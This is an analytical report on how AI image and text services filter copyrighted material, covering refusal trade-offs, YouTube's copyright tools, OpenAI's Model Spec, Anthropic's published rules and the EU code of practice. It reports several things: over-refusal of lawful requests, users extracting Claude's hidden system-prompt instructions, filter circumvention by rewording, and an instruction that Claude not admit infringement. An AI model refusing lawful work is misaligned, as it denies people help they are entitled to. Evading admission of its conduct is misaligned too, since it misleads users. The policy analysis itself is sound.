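A company that wants fewer infringing pictures can set its filter to block anything suspicious, but the filter will then block more lawful pictures too. The two versions of DALL-E 3, one in ChatGPT and one in the developer interface, show how large that increase can be. Cheng and colleagues suspected that both used the same filters, with stricter settings in ChatGPT because it served the general public.

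Suppose 1,000 requests involve copyrighted work and 900 of them are lawful. If the refusal rates from the test applied, the results would be:

| Version | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface | About 50 of 900 | About 66 of 100 |
| ChatGPT | 423 of 900 | 28 of 100 |

The stricter version stops about 38 more unlawful requests and about 374 more lawful ones, or about ten lawful requests for each unlawful one. If half of the requests were unlawful, the ratio would be closer to one to one. Most lawful requests from real users are easier to judge than those in the test, so the true ratio is probably lower. Only OpenAI could calculate it, because nobody else knows the mix of requests.

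Filters that let infringing pictures through attract more attention than filters that block lawful ones. A studio's lawyers can generate pictures that get past a filter and attach them to a complaint, as Disney and Universal did with Midjourney, but nobody can produce an equivalent set of lawful pictures that a service refused to make. Given the costs described earlier, a company that hears mainly about infringing pictures will tend to fix that problem rather than the blocking of lawful ones.

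Under-blocking is still common. Most of the models that Hoag and colleagues tested produced something recognisable in response to 30% to 45% of the prompts, and the three that refused most produced recognisable pictures least often. In one illustrative set of 56 requests for Wonder Woman, the models refused 15 and drew her in 40. These figures explain why studios keep asking for stricter filters, but they don't measure infringement, because a recognisable picture isn't always an infringing one.

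People who measure under-blocking also have to make legal assumptions. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models images of book extracts, news articles, song lyrics and software manuals, and asked them to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. They found that 11 generally failed to respect copyright. But a woman who photographs a page of a book she owns and asks for a translation may be acting lawfully. Xu and colleagues were quick to count copying as a violation, much as Cheng and colleagues counted educational requests as lawful without examining each one.

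Companies can reduce infringement by improving their filters as well as by making them stricter. In the copyright test by Cheng and colleagues, Imagen 3 refused more of the harmless prompts than DALL-E 3's developer interface did and fewer of the harmful ones, so a better filter could have improved both results. Developing a better filter costs a company money, whereas tightening an existing one costs almost nothing.

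Xu and colleagues found that training could also make the problem worse. Models trained to be more aware of copyright often rejected any material, even for legitimate tasks, because they couldn't distinguish expired copyrights from current ones. The team instead proposed a tool that looks up a text's status online before warning the model. But if the page carries a copyright notice, the tool skips the search and treats the text as protected. Publishers often print such notices in new editions of old books to cover an introduction or notes. A model could therefore refuse to copy Dickens's words for a reader who photographed *A Tale of Two Cities* in a modern paperback with the notice in view.

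## Whether large claimants get more protection than small ones

YouTube gives its strongest copyright tool to a few thousand rights holders and offers everyone else slower ones. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, an article about YouTube, describes platforms' copyright policies as heavily shaped by regulation that favours major corporate owners. If generative models are governed the same way, they will refuse more requests to copy Disney's characters than requests to copy an illustrator's only character. This is hard to check because large companies' works are usually also the ones models copy most easily, which could itself explain the extra refusals.

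### Four tools on YouTube

Suppose an independent singer finds a copy of her music video on someone else's YouTube channel. She can request its removal through a web form open to every copyright owner. Once YouTube accepts her request, she also gets the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for more copies of the video she reported. Channels in the YouTube Partner Program, which shares advertising income with video creators, get this tool automatically and can use it to find copies of anything they uploaded first.

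When YouTube's Copyright Match Tool finds a match, the copyright owner can email the uploader, request removal or archive the match. She can't take the advertising money from the copy, as a record label with Content ID could. An owner who has sent many valid requests may qualify for an enterprise version, which lets her request the removal of many videos at once. YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool* explains that this version can also search public videos for the owner's material.

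Applicants to Content ID have to show that they need to manage copyright on a large scale, that they understand the law and that they have the resources to run the system. Rejected applicants can reapply after 90 days.

| Tool | Who can use it | What the owner can do | Active users in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Any copyright owner | Request removal and stop the same video from returning | 295,531 |
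| Copyright Match Tool | Partner Program channels and people with a valid removal request | Find copies, then contact the uploader or request removal | 173,338 |
| Enterprise Copyright Match Tool | Owners with many valid requests | Search for copies and request removals in bulk | Not in these figures |
| Content ID | Studios, labels, collecting societies and service providers that qualify | Block, earn money from or track matches automatically | 4,454 |

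TorrentFreak reports that in 2025, Content ID's active users made 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, averaging about 562,000 claims each, and that people who used the web form averaged roughly nine removals. By December 2024, Content ID had earned rights holders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue. Owners who had only YouTube's other tools could not earn any of this revenue.

The gap doesn't prove that YouTube treats small owners unfairly. The company says that its Content ID partners own the hit songs and new films that people reuse most, so they have more to claim. Some of the 4,454 users also act for many smaller owners. The middle tier, the Copyright Match Tool, was available to more than 3 million channels by December 2023, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

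### Abuse of the open form

YouTube limits access to its other tools because people abuse the web form, which is open to everyone. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests sent through the form to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. In its report for late 2022, YouTube says the usual offenders pretend to be a celebrity or a large company, try to remove a competitor's videos or hide criticism, or backdate their work so that they appear to have made it first. A bad Content ID reference file also does far more damage than a false removal request.

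This is a good argument for vetting, but a weaker one for favouring large companies. YouTube selects people for its restricted tools partly on their record of valid requests, so we would expect them to abuse the tools less, whether they are large claimants or small ones. An independent singer with a clean record might be just as reliable as a label. The comparison also covers only the tools for requesting removals, which leaves out Content ID.

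The risk of automatic blocking also doesn't explain why the singer can't earn money from a copy. YouTube could have an employee check her request and then let her claim the advertising revenue, without giving her software that acts on thousands of videos. Such checks would cost money, and the prospect of payment would attract more false claimants. Music In Africa's *YouTube pays $12b via Content ID, boosts music monetisation* mentions that copyright owners have taken legal action over access to Content ID.

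### Several thousand test videos

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested how well the restricted system works. They summarised the results in a public abstract in 2025. They uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube, using different types of copyrighted work, and recorded which ones Content ID flagged.

In a test, Content ID failed to flag 45% of the videos it should have flagged, and flagged 45% of those it should have left alone. On the most natural reading of those rates, it would flag 550 of 1,000 infringing test videos and 450 of 1,000 lawful ones, which is not much better than chance. The researchers chose the videos and may have picked many difficult cases, so these percentages don't apply to everything people upload. The abstract doesn't give the margin of error or a separate accuracy rate for the matching software.

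The team blamed the wrongful flags on copyright trolls, people who claim material they have no right to control, more than on the software, which they called advanced. YouTube's vetting had evidently not kept the trolls out. Content ID also didn't account for differences in copyright between countries, so it could presumably flag a recording in a place where anyone may use it.

Major labels used Content ID more effectively than independent labels, and it protected their music better. Bechtold and colleagues think YouTube's access rules are the main cause. The difference is the most direct evidence that large owners get more protection on a platform, though the abstract gives no figures for the two groups. Independent labels may also supply fewer or poorer reference files because they have fewer staff, a disadvantage that easier access alone wouldn't fix.

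### A new company and an old recording

A small claimant can still do a lot of damage if it knows how the system works. In *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, Gault (2026) describes the case of Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician who recorded a 50-second version of a Bulgarian folk song during the pandemic. Her video had about 125,000 views when it disappeared from YouTube in October 2026, after a company called Media Nov Records filed a copyright complaint against it.

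Shokin sent two counter-notices, as Section 512 allows, but YouTube rejected both. It checks counter-notices before forwarding them, and in late 2022 it accepted fewer than a quarter. In its last reply, YouTube said it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason and told her to contact Media Nov, which it treated as the copyright holder. She emailed the company and looked for a working phone number, without success.

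Media Nov claims on its website to date from 1996, but corporate records show that it was founded in 2025. It told 404 Media that it ran 500 YouTube channels. After the reporter got in touch, the company asked Shokin for proof that the recording was hers, then withdrew its complaint minutes later. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) adds that her video returned about 24 hours later. Media Nov still claimed certain rights connected with the song and mentioned a Bulgarian composer's well-known arrangement, but didn't identify the work behind its complaint.

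Media Nov was barely a year old, so being an established rights holder can't explain its success. It may not even have needed Content ID, because a copyright strike follows a removal request, which any owner can send. It had the advantage of complaining first to YouTube, which usually acts on complaints. Shokin recovered her video only when a journalist intervened.

On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced a tool that detects AI copies of artists' singing. Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, reports that artists and their representatives can ask YouTube to remove a copy or leave it up, but can't yet earn money from it. If YouTube admits unsigned singers, they will get a form of automatic detection that, in music, it has so far reserved mostly for large catalogues. If it admits only artists with established representatives, the tool will widen the gap between large and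 small claimants.

### Who heard about Sora's opt-out

OpenAI also dealt with large copyright owners first. Studios and talent agencies heard about Sora 2's opt-out rule before the launch, but Barkin warned in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that smaller creators "may be left in the dark". Owners could use the opt-out form for only one character at a time.

As far as the press accounts show, OpenAI didn't publicly explain why it rejected blanket requests. One practical reason is that a filter needs a list of characters to block, which a request to block "everything Disney owns" doesn't provide. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, points out that OpenAI had itself criticised opt-out schemes for training data because of "significant implementation challenges". Another reason is commercial, since any character that nobody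 listed stayed available to attract users.

The rule about separate requests was harder on Disney, which owns hundreds of characters, than on an illustrator who owns one. The illustrator was at a disadvantage because nobody was likely to call her before the launch. OpenAI's promise three days later to move towards opt-in should have helped her more than it helped Disney, since she would no longer need to know about the opt-out form. But a filter can refuse only what it recognises, and it is more likely to recognise Elsa than the hero of an obscure webcomic.

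### The promised Media Manager

OpenAI once planned a tool that might have reached people like her. In *Our approach to data and AI* (May 2024), it announced Media Manager, which would let creators identify their works and choose whether OpenAI could use them for training. The software was supposed to recognise copyrighted text, pictures, sound and video across many sources. OpenAI wanted it ready by 2025.

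*OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) reports that a musician objected on social media that the plan, a tool called Media Manager, did nothing about the material OpenAI had already collected. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI’s vison for a social contract* describes the company's promise to consult creators as strikingly similar to the talks between platforms and rights holders under Article 17. BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) reports that Media Manager still hadn't appeared by January 2025.

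In October 2026 OpenAI announced a narrower plan in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. It promised to honour a shared signal in robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may collect. A publisher could then give several AI companies the same instruction at once. OpenAI planned to implement the signal in the following months, and the announcement doesn't mention Media Manager.

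Robots.txt suits a newspaper that runs its own website, but it does little for an illustrator whose drawings circulate on social media and fan sites, because she can't edit those sites' files. In 2024, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution for this reason and offered Media Manager as the answer. Both measures concern training, so neither would directly make a model refuse to draw her character.

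### Who gets a contract

In a 2024 announcement, OpenAI named the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, Prisa Media and Axel Springer as partners whose journalism it would display in ChatGPT. OpenAI already had contracts with these publishers, but it had only promised individual creators software that it would release later.

What each side had to sell may have mattered, as well as its size. OpenAI (2024) told the U.S. Copyright Office that it doesn't sign partnerships solely to get publicly available data. It pays for material it can't otherwise reach, such as archives, and for uses that would go beyond fair use, such as showing long extracts. An illustrator who has put all her work online to find customers has no private archive to offer, and by OpenAI's reasoning, the company can already use her published work without paying her.

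Disney's Sora deal involved stock warrants (rights to buy shares) and no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). An individual artist couldn't have negotiated on those terms. ByteDance's memorandum is also with a large claimant, the MPA. Because the memorandum's terms are secret, independent animators can't tell whether its guardrails cover their work.

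### Living artists and the Ghibli style

OpenAI blocks prompts that name living artists but not prompts that name studios, which favours individuals over at least one famous studio. It adopted this rule after users posted a flood of pictures on social media in March 2025 in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Jackson reports that OpenAI kept the rule for Sora 2 and included the Ghibli style in its own demonstration of the app.

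Under this rule, a prompt naming Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed many of its films, should have failed in 2025, while one naming the studio could succeed. The two prompts describe much the same picture. Copyright protects neither style, so the law doesn't explain the difference. The studio clearly didn't get better treatment for being larger. OpenAI may have thought imitating a named person looked worse than imitating a company. It may also have wanted to keep a style that was bringing in users.

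Even so, the rule probably helps well-known artists most. A language model that checks prompts could refuse any prompt that says "in the style of" and a name, even a name that wasn't in its training data. But the refusal prevents very little if the image model can't imitate the artist from the name. Someone who wants to imitate an unknown illustrator can upload one of her drawings and ask for more like it, without typing a name.

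### Fame and influence

If models refuse Disney characters more often than webcomic characters, the reason could be Disney's greater influence, but Disney's characters are also easier for a model to reproduce. OpenAI explained in a 2024 announcement that a model is more likely to repeat material that appears often in its training data, for instance because many websites quote it. Pictures of Elsa are common online, so a developer has good reason to block her even if Disney never complains.

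Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for Elsa and another 1,000 ask for the hero of a small webcomic. The model draws a good likeness of Elsa 900 times and of the webcomic hero 10 times. An output filter that stopped every good likeness would refuse 900 pictures of Elsa and 10 of the webcomic hero. Disney would get 90 times as many refusals, even though the filter treated both owners identically and let no good copies through for either.

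Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to compare protection. It would be better to count the recognisable copies that reach users, then check whether the filter stops a larger share of the copies of big companies' work. Even this comparison needs care, because people request famous characters far more often, and a developer with limited time would sensibly start with those.

Fame and a large owner don't guarantee a refusal. While Sora was refusing to generate Dracula, who is out of copyright, it was still generating Lego figures, which belong to one of the world's largest toy companies. Neither the risk of copying nor the owner's size explains both results. Lego may not have objected, or OpenAI may have set up its new filter badly.

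### A test that could separate them

A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing characters that a model draws equally well but whose owners differ in size. Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that became an internet meme, would be a good candidate because one cartoonist, Matt Furie, created it. The researcher could pair it with a studio character that the model draws about as reliably.

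To pair the characters, a researcher would have to measure how well the model draws each one without its filters. Outsiders can't switch off the filters in ChatGPT or Gemini. An open-weight model could stand in for these systems, though it may have learned from different pictures. The researcher could instead upload a clear image of each character and ask for a new scene. The model could then copy a character it had never seen in training, which would remove most of the advantage that fame gives.

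She would send the same prompts for both groups on the same day and check the results for silent substitutions as well as open refusals. If the true refusal rates were 70% for large owners' characters and 50% for small owners', she would need about 93 characters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 60% and 50%, she would need about 390. She would need different characters, not repeated requests for one such as Pepe, because a filter that blocks a name once will usually block it again.

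Ten prompts for each of 186 characters would cost about $74 at four cents a picture. Finding 93 small owners whose characters a model can draw well would be much harder, because characters famous enough for that are often bought by large companies. Uploading reference images would make the search easier, but the test would measure how the service handles those images, which may go through different filters from text prompts.

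Testing two more groups of characters would make the results easier to interpret. Famous characters in the public domain would show how often a model refuses when there is no owner to complain. Minor characters from large studios would be even more useful. If a model refuses a prompt that names a forgotten Disney sidekick it can't draw, the risk of copying hardly explains the refusal, and the developer may well have used a list of Disney's characters.

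A difference in refusal rates between equally reproducible characters would show that ownership matters, but it wouldn't prove that complaints caused the refusals. A developer might block studio characters before anyone complains because studios can afford to sue. To test the effect of complaints, a researcher could recruit small owners with real grievances, randomly choose half to write to the developer, and see whether refusals increased for that half. She couldn't randomly assign Disney, but she could compare how long small owners waited for a change with Disney's wait of at most two months after its letter to Google.

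### Protection that others have won

Small owners can benefit from rules that large ones demanded. If a studio persuades a developer to filter all copyrighted characters, the filter may also block a webcomic hero whose creator never complained. Bryan Cranston's complaint about Sora led to a promise that also covered people who had not spoken up.

Small owners can use YouTube's Content ID through intermediaries. A songwriter may belong to a collecting society, which manages rights for many members, or pay a service provider to submit reference files and handle claims. YouTube says many owners prefer this. The few thousand accounts with Content ID access therefore protect far more people than their number suggests, but the songwriter gives up part of her income and depends on someone else to manage her claims properly. Major labels still did better in the upload audit, which suggests that these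 intermediaries haven't closed the gap.

Collective bodies can also press AI companies on their members' behalf. SAG-AFTRA negotiated with OpenAI for performers who couldn't have got a meeting themselves, and CODA wrote to OpenAI for a group of Japanese companies. These bodies tend to ask for what their members need. A film studio mainly wants a model to recognise its characters, whereas an unknown illustrator needs protection against someone who uploads her drawing, which the model has no way to identify as hers.

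A service could refuse to animate any uploaded character unless the user proved ownership. Disney could produce registration certificates for its characters, but an illustrator who had never registered her work might be unable to get her own drawing animated.

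## How complaints reach the written rules for model behaviour

When a service refuses to animate an illustrator's own drawing, the illustrator can at least look up the company's published rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a behaviour specification, a written statement of how their models should behave, and most AI companies also have a usage policy, which sets rules for customers. A complaint might change these documents, which users can read and criticise, or only the filters around a model, which users have to guess at from what gets blocked.

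### One sentence on creators

OpenAI released the first version of its specification, the Model Spec, in May 2024. One rule was headed "Respect creators and their rights". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the rule and questioned both of its examples. The rule had barely changed by 27 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published a version in which a model "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful.

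In the first example, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the model declines to give them in full but offers to analyse the themes. In the second, a user links to a news article from 2020, and the model replies that it can't get past the paywall. Neither example involves a character, a voice or a parody.

Both examples match disputes that began before May 2024. In July 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing because the feature sometimes showed the full text of a page, and said it wanted "to do right by content owners". Music publishers sued Anthropic over lyrics that October, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over its articles in December. Publishers' complaints may therefore have influenced the rule from the beginning, but this is only an inference, because lyrics and paywalled news are obvious examples for anyone writing a rule about copyright.

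The October 2025 version lists the creators rule under "restricted content", together with private data and instructions for weapons. In this category, OpenAI allows an exception for work on text that the user supplies, but not for informational or historical purposes. OpenAI labels some refusals as mistakes in the neighbouring privacy rule, such as withholding a mayor's office number, but gives no such example in the creators rule. People who train and test the models therefore have an example of a correct refusal of lyrics, but none showing that refusing a lawful parody would be wrong.

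The creators rule has also moved up in rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the "platform" rules in February 2025, when those rules had the same authority as OpenAI's own system messages. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that in September 2025 the company renamed this level "root" and placed it above system messages. Under the written rules, OpenAI can no longer relax the creators rule through a hidden system message, although such a message could still be stricter. The change applied to every rule at that level, so it is poor evidence of pressure from copyright owners.

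### Parents changed the text more than studios did

The dispute over Sora 2 is a good test of whether rights holders can change the Spec. OpenAI revised the Spec 24 days after Sam Altman promised rights holders more control over their characters, and a week after its joint statement with Bryan Cranston, but the rule on creators still consisted of one sentence and two examples about text.

OpenAI's release notes describe four updates in 2025 and 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions copyright:

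| Update | Main subjects | Dispute in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | AI agents; levels of authority | Studios sued Midjourney |
| 27 October 2025 | Delusions and mania; emotional reliance on chatbots | Studios, performers and the King estate objected to Sora 2 |
| 18 December 2025 | Users aged 13 to 17 | A German court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics |
| 18 August 2026 | Relationships between chatbots and teenagers; false premises | Studios demanded changes to Seedance |

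The German case concerned exactly the situation in the Spec's first example. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in November 2024, and a Munich court ruled a year later that the company's models had memorised and reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI did not need to write a new rule in response, because the existing rule already required its models to refuse, but they had not followed it.

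The Spec reflects complaints about harm to teenagers much more clearly. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In October the company extended the Spec's section on self-harm, in December it added principles for users under 18, and the following August it revised its guidance on teenagers again. The lawsuit may not have caused all of these changes, since regulators were also investigating chatbots and OpenAI was consulting mental health experts. But the updates show that OpenAI revises the Spec on subjects people have complained about.

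Part of the difference is probably practical. A model has to judge from a conversation whether a teenager is in distress, so its developer needs to describe good judgement. A company can block pictures of Elsa by giving a filter her name and some reference images. It also benefits from showing parents a written policy on teenagers, whereas a published list of protected characters would invite complaints from every owner it left out.

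OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises the changes, which include a long section on memory and the removal of most detailed style rules. It does not mention copyright. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

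Mowshowitz noticed one change that could affect copyright. OpenAI's description of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law and less on preventing physical harm. Copyright infringement is illegal, so the new wording could support stricter refusals, though not refusals of lawful parody.

### What the Model Spec leaves out

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI writes that it may block particular requests or respond to reports about unauthorised content, but that these measures are "beyond the scope of the Model Spec". A studio's letter of complaint would usually count as such a report.

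OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and doesn't include every internal policy distinction. OpenAI could therefore add a fictional character to a filter after a complaint without changing or contradicting the Spec. The same post attributes most updates to public feedback, problems found inside the company, policy changes and new products. Legal staff are among those who comment on drafts. A rights holder's complaint could reach the text through any of these routes, but readers would see only the revised wording.

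In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the section on limits as "fully covering all the reasons" the company intends its models to refuse requests. A month later, OpenAI began refusing to generate pictures in the style of living artists. The rule on creators that OpenAI published that October doesn't mention style. OpenAI may have considered the refusal part of its image service rather than the model's behaviour, but an artist who read the rule wouldn't learn that the protection existed.

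If local law forces a model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the Spec requires the model to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. This rule wouldn't obviously apply to a promise OpenAI made voluntarily to a studio, because no law would require the omission. The rule also covers only the model's own answers, so a separate filter could block a finished picture without giving a reason.

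A model may not follow even a clear rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Spec, and in March 2026 it published tests that measure compliance with each section. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and explain how they ensure it. For copyright, that would mean reporting both how often a model prints protected lyrics and how often it refuses lawful requests, because a company that reported only the first could improve its score by refusing everything.

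### Claude's constitution and its search instructions

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help people infringe them, but also recognises that analysis, brief quotation and parody can be legitimate. This is more specific than OpenAI's rule and more favourable to users, because it names some uses that copyright owners can't always forbid.

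Anthropic also wants Claude to consider legal and financial harm that Claude's own actions would cause the company. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Spec. Both companies therefore treat the risk of lawsuits as a legitimate consideration in deciding how their models behave, though neither names a particular claimant in these passages.

Claude's system prompt has been much stricter. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, but the version it released in May 2025 omitted the instructions for tools such as web search. Users got Claude to output the missing part, and the programmer Simon Willison published an analysis of it. When drawing on search results, Claude was allowed at most one quotation per answer, of fewer than 15 words. It was never allowed to reproduce song lyrics, even approximately. If a user accused it of copyright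 infringement, it was not to admit to it, on the grounds that it wasn't a lawyer.

Copyright law has no 15-word limit. A critic may need to quote 40 words to show how a passage works, while 14 words could be most of a short poem. A fixed number is easier for a model to follow than the four fair use factors, which may be why Anthropic chose one. The instruction about admitting infringement is harder to explain without some concern about lawsuits.

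An earlier instruction also focused on lyrics. In 2024 users reported that Anthropic was adding a hidden warning to some of their messages, telling Claude not to reproduce copyrighted material such as songs and parts of books. It also warned Claude about requests to reproduce a text with only minor changes. Claude could still summarise and quote from a document the user had supplied. People recovered these instructions from the model's own output, so the exact wording is uncertain.

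The timing suggests a connection with the music publishers' lawsuit. Under the agreement that Judge Lee approved on 2 January 2025, Anthropic had to apply its lyric guardrails to new products. It launched web search 11 weeks later, on 20 March. The agreement would lead us to expect a ban on lyrics in the search instructions, but Anthropic could also have met its obligation with a filter and written the ban for other reasons. The court file documents the obligation to have guardrails, but only the dates connect that obligation to the ban.

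The agreement covers only the publishers' lyrics, so it doesn't explain the limit on quoting news articles and other web pages. News organisations had sued several AI companies by then, and a search tool that reproduces an article gives readers less reason to visit the site that published it. Anthropic could have anticipated complaints about this even if it had received none.

### Rules for customers

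Usage policies are less useful for tracing complaints, because most of them forbid infringement in general terms. Google's policy of 17 December 2024 prohibited using its generative AI to violate other people's intellectual property rights, but allowed for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Disney wrote to Google almost exactly a year later, and Gemini then began refusing prompts for Disney characters. Google already had a rule that could justify those refusals.

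xAI had a relevant rule in place before the scandal over Grok's altered photographs too. Its policy of 2 January 2025 prohibited violations of copyright and of the right of publicity, and separately banned pornographic depictions of real people. The rule didn't prevent the flood of sexualised images about a year later. Midjourney's terms likewise forbid users to infringe copyright, yet the company has some of the weakest protection for studio characters. A policy of this kind mainly makes the customer responsible, and the company still has to decide whether its software will enforce it.

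OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 were more detailed about likeness, prohibiting the use of a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what was authentic. OpenAI published them nine days after the joint statement with Cranston and SAG-AFTRA, which is consistent with a response to performers. However, it presented them as a single set of rules for all its products, so it may already have been preparing the change.

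The Model Spec's privacy rule covers private information, such as a public official's personal phone number, but doesn't address whether a model may imitate someone's face or voice. An actor looking for OpenAI's promise about consent would therefore have found more in the company's rules for customers than in this part of the Model Spec.

### A complaint channel for rights holders

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, gives rights holders a way to complain without a lawsuit or a business deal. It covers developers of large text, image and video models. Three of the five measures in its copyright chapter are about the developer's copyright policy and how it collects training material from the web.

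Under the fourth measure, companies that sign agree to use "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their usage policies or terms. Here, at least, outside pressure leads directly to a written rule, though the rule binds customers and doesn't specify what the model should refuse.

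Under the fifth measure, signatories name a contact point and let rights holders submit complaints electronically. Collecting societies and other representatives can complain on a rights holder's behalf. Complaints must be precise and include supporting evidence. The signatory must deal with each complaint diligently and within a reasonable time, unless it is clearly unfounded or repeats one the signatory has already answered.

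A complaint under the code is weaker than a takedown notice because it must allege that the company broke its commitments under the copyright chapter. An illustrator can't just demand that a model stop drawing her character. She would have to argue that the company's safeguards had failed to prevent the model from copying her work. The safeguard requirement covers material from the training data, and she may not know whether her drawings were in it. The code also sets no fixed deadline for handling complaints and doesn't require companies to publish them or their answers.

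Unlike Content ID, this complaint channel is open to small owners without a large catalogue. It could narrow the gap between them and large owners if a company takes their complaints seriously. Studios and labels will still find it easier to produce evidence, since they can pay people to test models systematically.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among more than two dozen companies that had signed by August 2025. Meta refused to sign, and Midjourney wasn't on the list of signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets its copyright obligations.

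The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers can use the code to show that they meet this requirement. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

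A signatory that ignored the illustrator wouldn't automatically be fined. The Commission would have to find a breach of the Act itself, which requires a copyright policy but doesn't set a maximum number of infringing pictures. The Commission also isn't meant to check training data work by work. The illustrator could still sue for infringement in a national court, because the code leaves her other legal rights intact.

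Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive requires platforms to give uploaders a way to challenge the blocking of their material. The AI code's copyright chapter gives nothing comparable to users whose lawful requests a model refuses. The code's safeguards are supposed to target only infringing copies, so a parodist whose request is refused could argue that a filter isn't proportionate, but the code gives her no right to submit that argument or receive an answer.

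A user whose request is refused can send feedback to OpenAI, which reports that public comments have led to many changes in its Model Spec. That gives her some influence over future rules but no decision on her own request. Rewording the prompt to get past the filter may carry a small risk, because OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, warns that people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access. OpenAI may never punish a harmless attempt to correct a mistaken refusal, but the user has no simple way to show that the refusal was mistaken.

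### Published principles and private rules

In one reading of these documents, companies write a general principle first, and complaints determine only how strictly they apply it. The dates mostly support this. OpenAI had a rule about creators more than a year before the Sora dispute, Google prohibited infringement before Disney's letter, and xAI banned pornographic likenesses before the surge of Grok images. The later changes affected what the services refused.

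But these principles are so broad that the dates are weaker evidence than they seem. "Respect creators" could justify blocking one song, every song or only exact copies. A company could follow a studio's instructions in detail without revising that sentence, so the unchanged text doesn't show that the studio had little influence.

On the other reading, private agreements and court orders create additional rules that don't appear in the public documents. The lyrics agreement and the MPA's unpublished memorandum with ByteDance support this reading. A Claude user wouldn't learn the terms of the lyrics agreement from the constitution. OpenAI leaves reports of unauthorised content outside the Spec, so it could have similar arrangements, but this doesn't prove that it does.

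The two readings differ most clearly over exceptions. If hidden instructions merely applied a published principle, they should allow whatever the principle allows. Anthropic's constitution recognises parody and short quotations as potentially legitimate, but the search instructions from May 2025 set a separate, stricter rule that banned lyrics in any form, even a single line. The ban was still in prompts that users extracted later in 2025, and Anthropic published the constitution, with its more permissive wording, after that.

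This is the best evidence for the second reading, though it comes from one company and mainly concerns lyrics. OpenAI's documents don't allow the same test, because the creators rule names no exceptions that a hidden instruction could contradict. A lawyer at Anthropic could also have written the search instructions without a publisher asking for them. The rules that users encounter are stricter than the published principle, but only the obligation to maintain lyric guardrails has a documented link to a complainant.

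### A parody of a recent song

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to parody a love song released in 2025, in which the singer boasts about his generosity. She wants new lyrics that make him sound stingy. To keep the song recognisable, the parody reuses 12 of the 40 words in the original chorus, or 30%, including the six-word opening line.

In the United States, she has a reasonable fair use argument because the joke is about the song itself. In the Supreme Court's 1994 parody case, the rap group 2 Live Crew had also copied an opening line, along with the bass riff, from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". If she used the same chorus to complain about her landlord, her US argument would be weaker. Under EU law, a parody doesn't have to make fun of the work it borrows from, so the landlord version might do better in Germany.

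OpenAI's rule on creators' rights doesn't settle her request for a parody. The model should be helpful and respect the songwriter's rights. It could reasonably write the parody, since new words don't reproduce the full lyrics. It could also refuse to repeat the opening line, since the rule makes no exception for humour.

She might get a different answer by pasting in the whole chorus and asking the model to change a few words. Under the Spec, models may edit or paraphrase text a user supplies, and should assume the user has permission to use it. They may not retrieve restricted material from its title in order to edit it. The request that copies more of the song could therefore be easier to justify under the Spec than the one that relies on the model's memory.

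Claude's constitution favours the parody, but the 2025 search instructions restrict it. If Claude looked up the song, it couldn't repeat the opening line, even though the line is well below the 15-word limit for other sources. It could still write a chorus with entirely new words. The 2024 warning about minor changes would also count against the pasted version.

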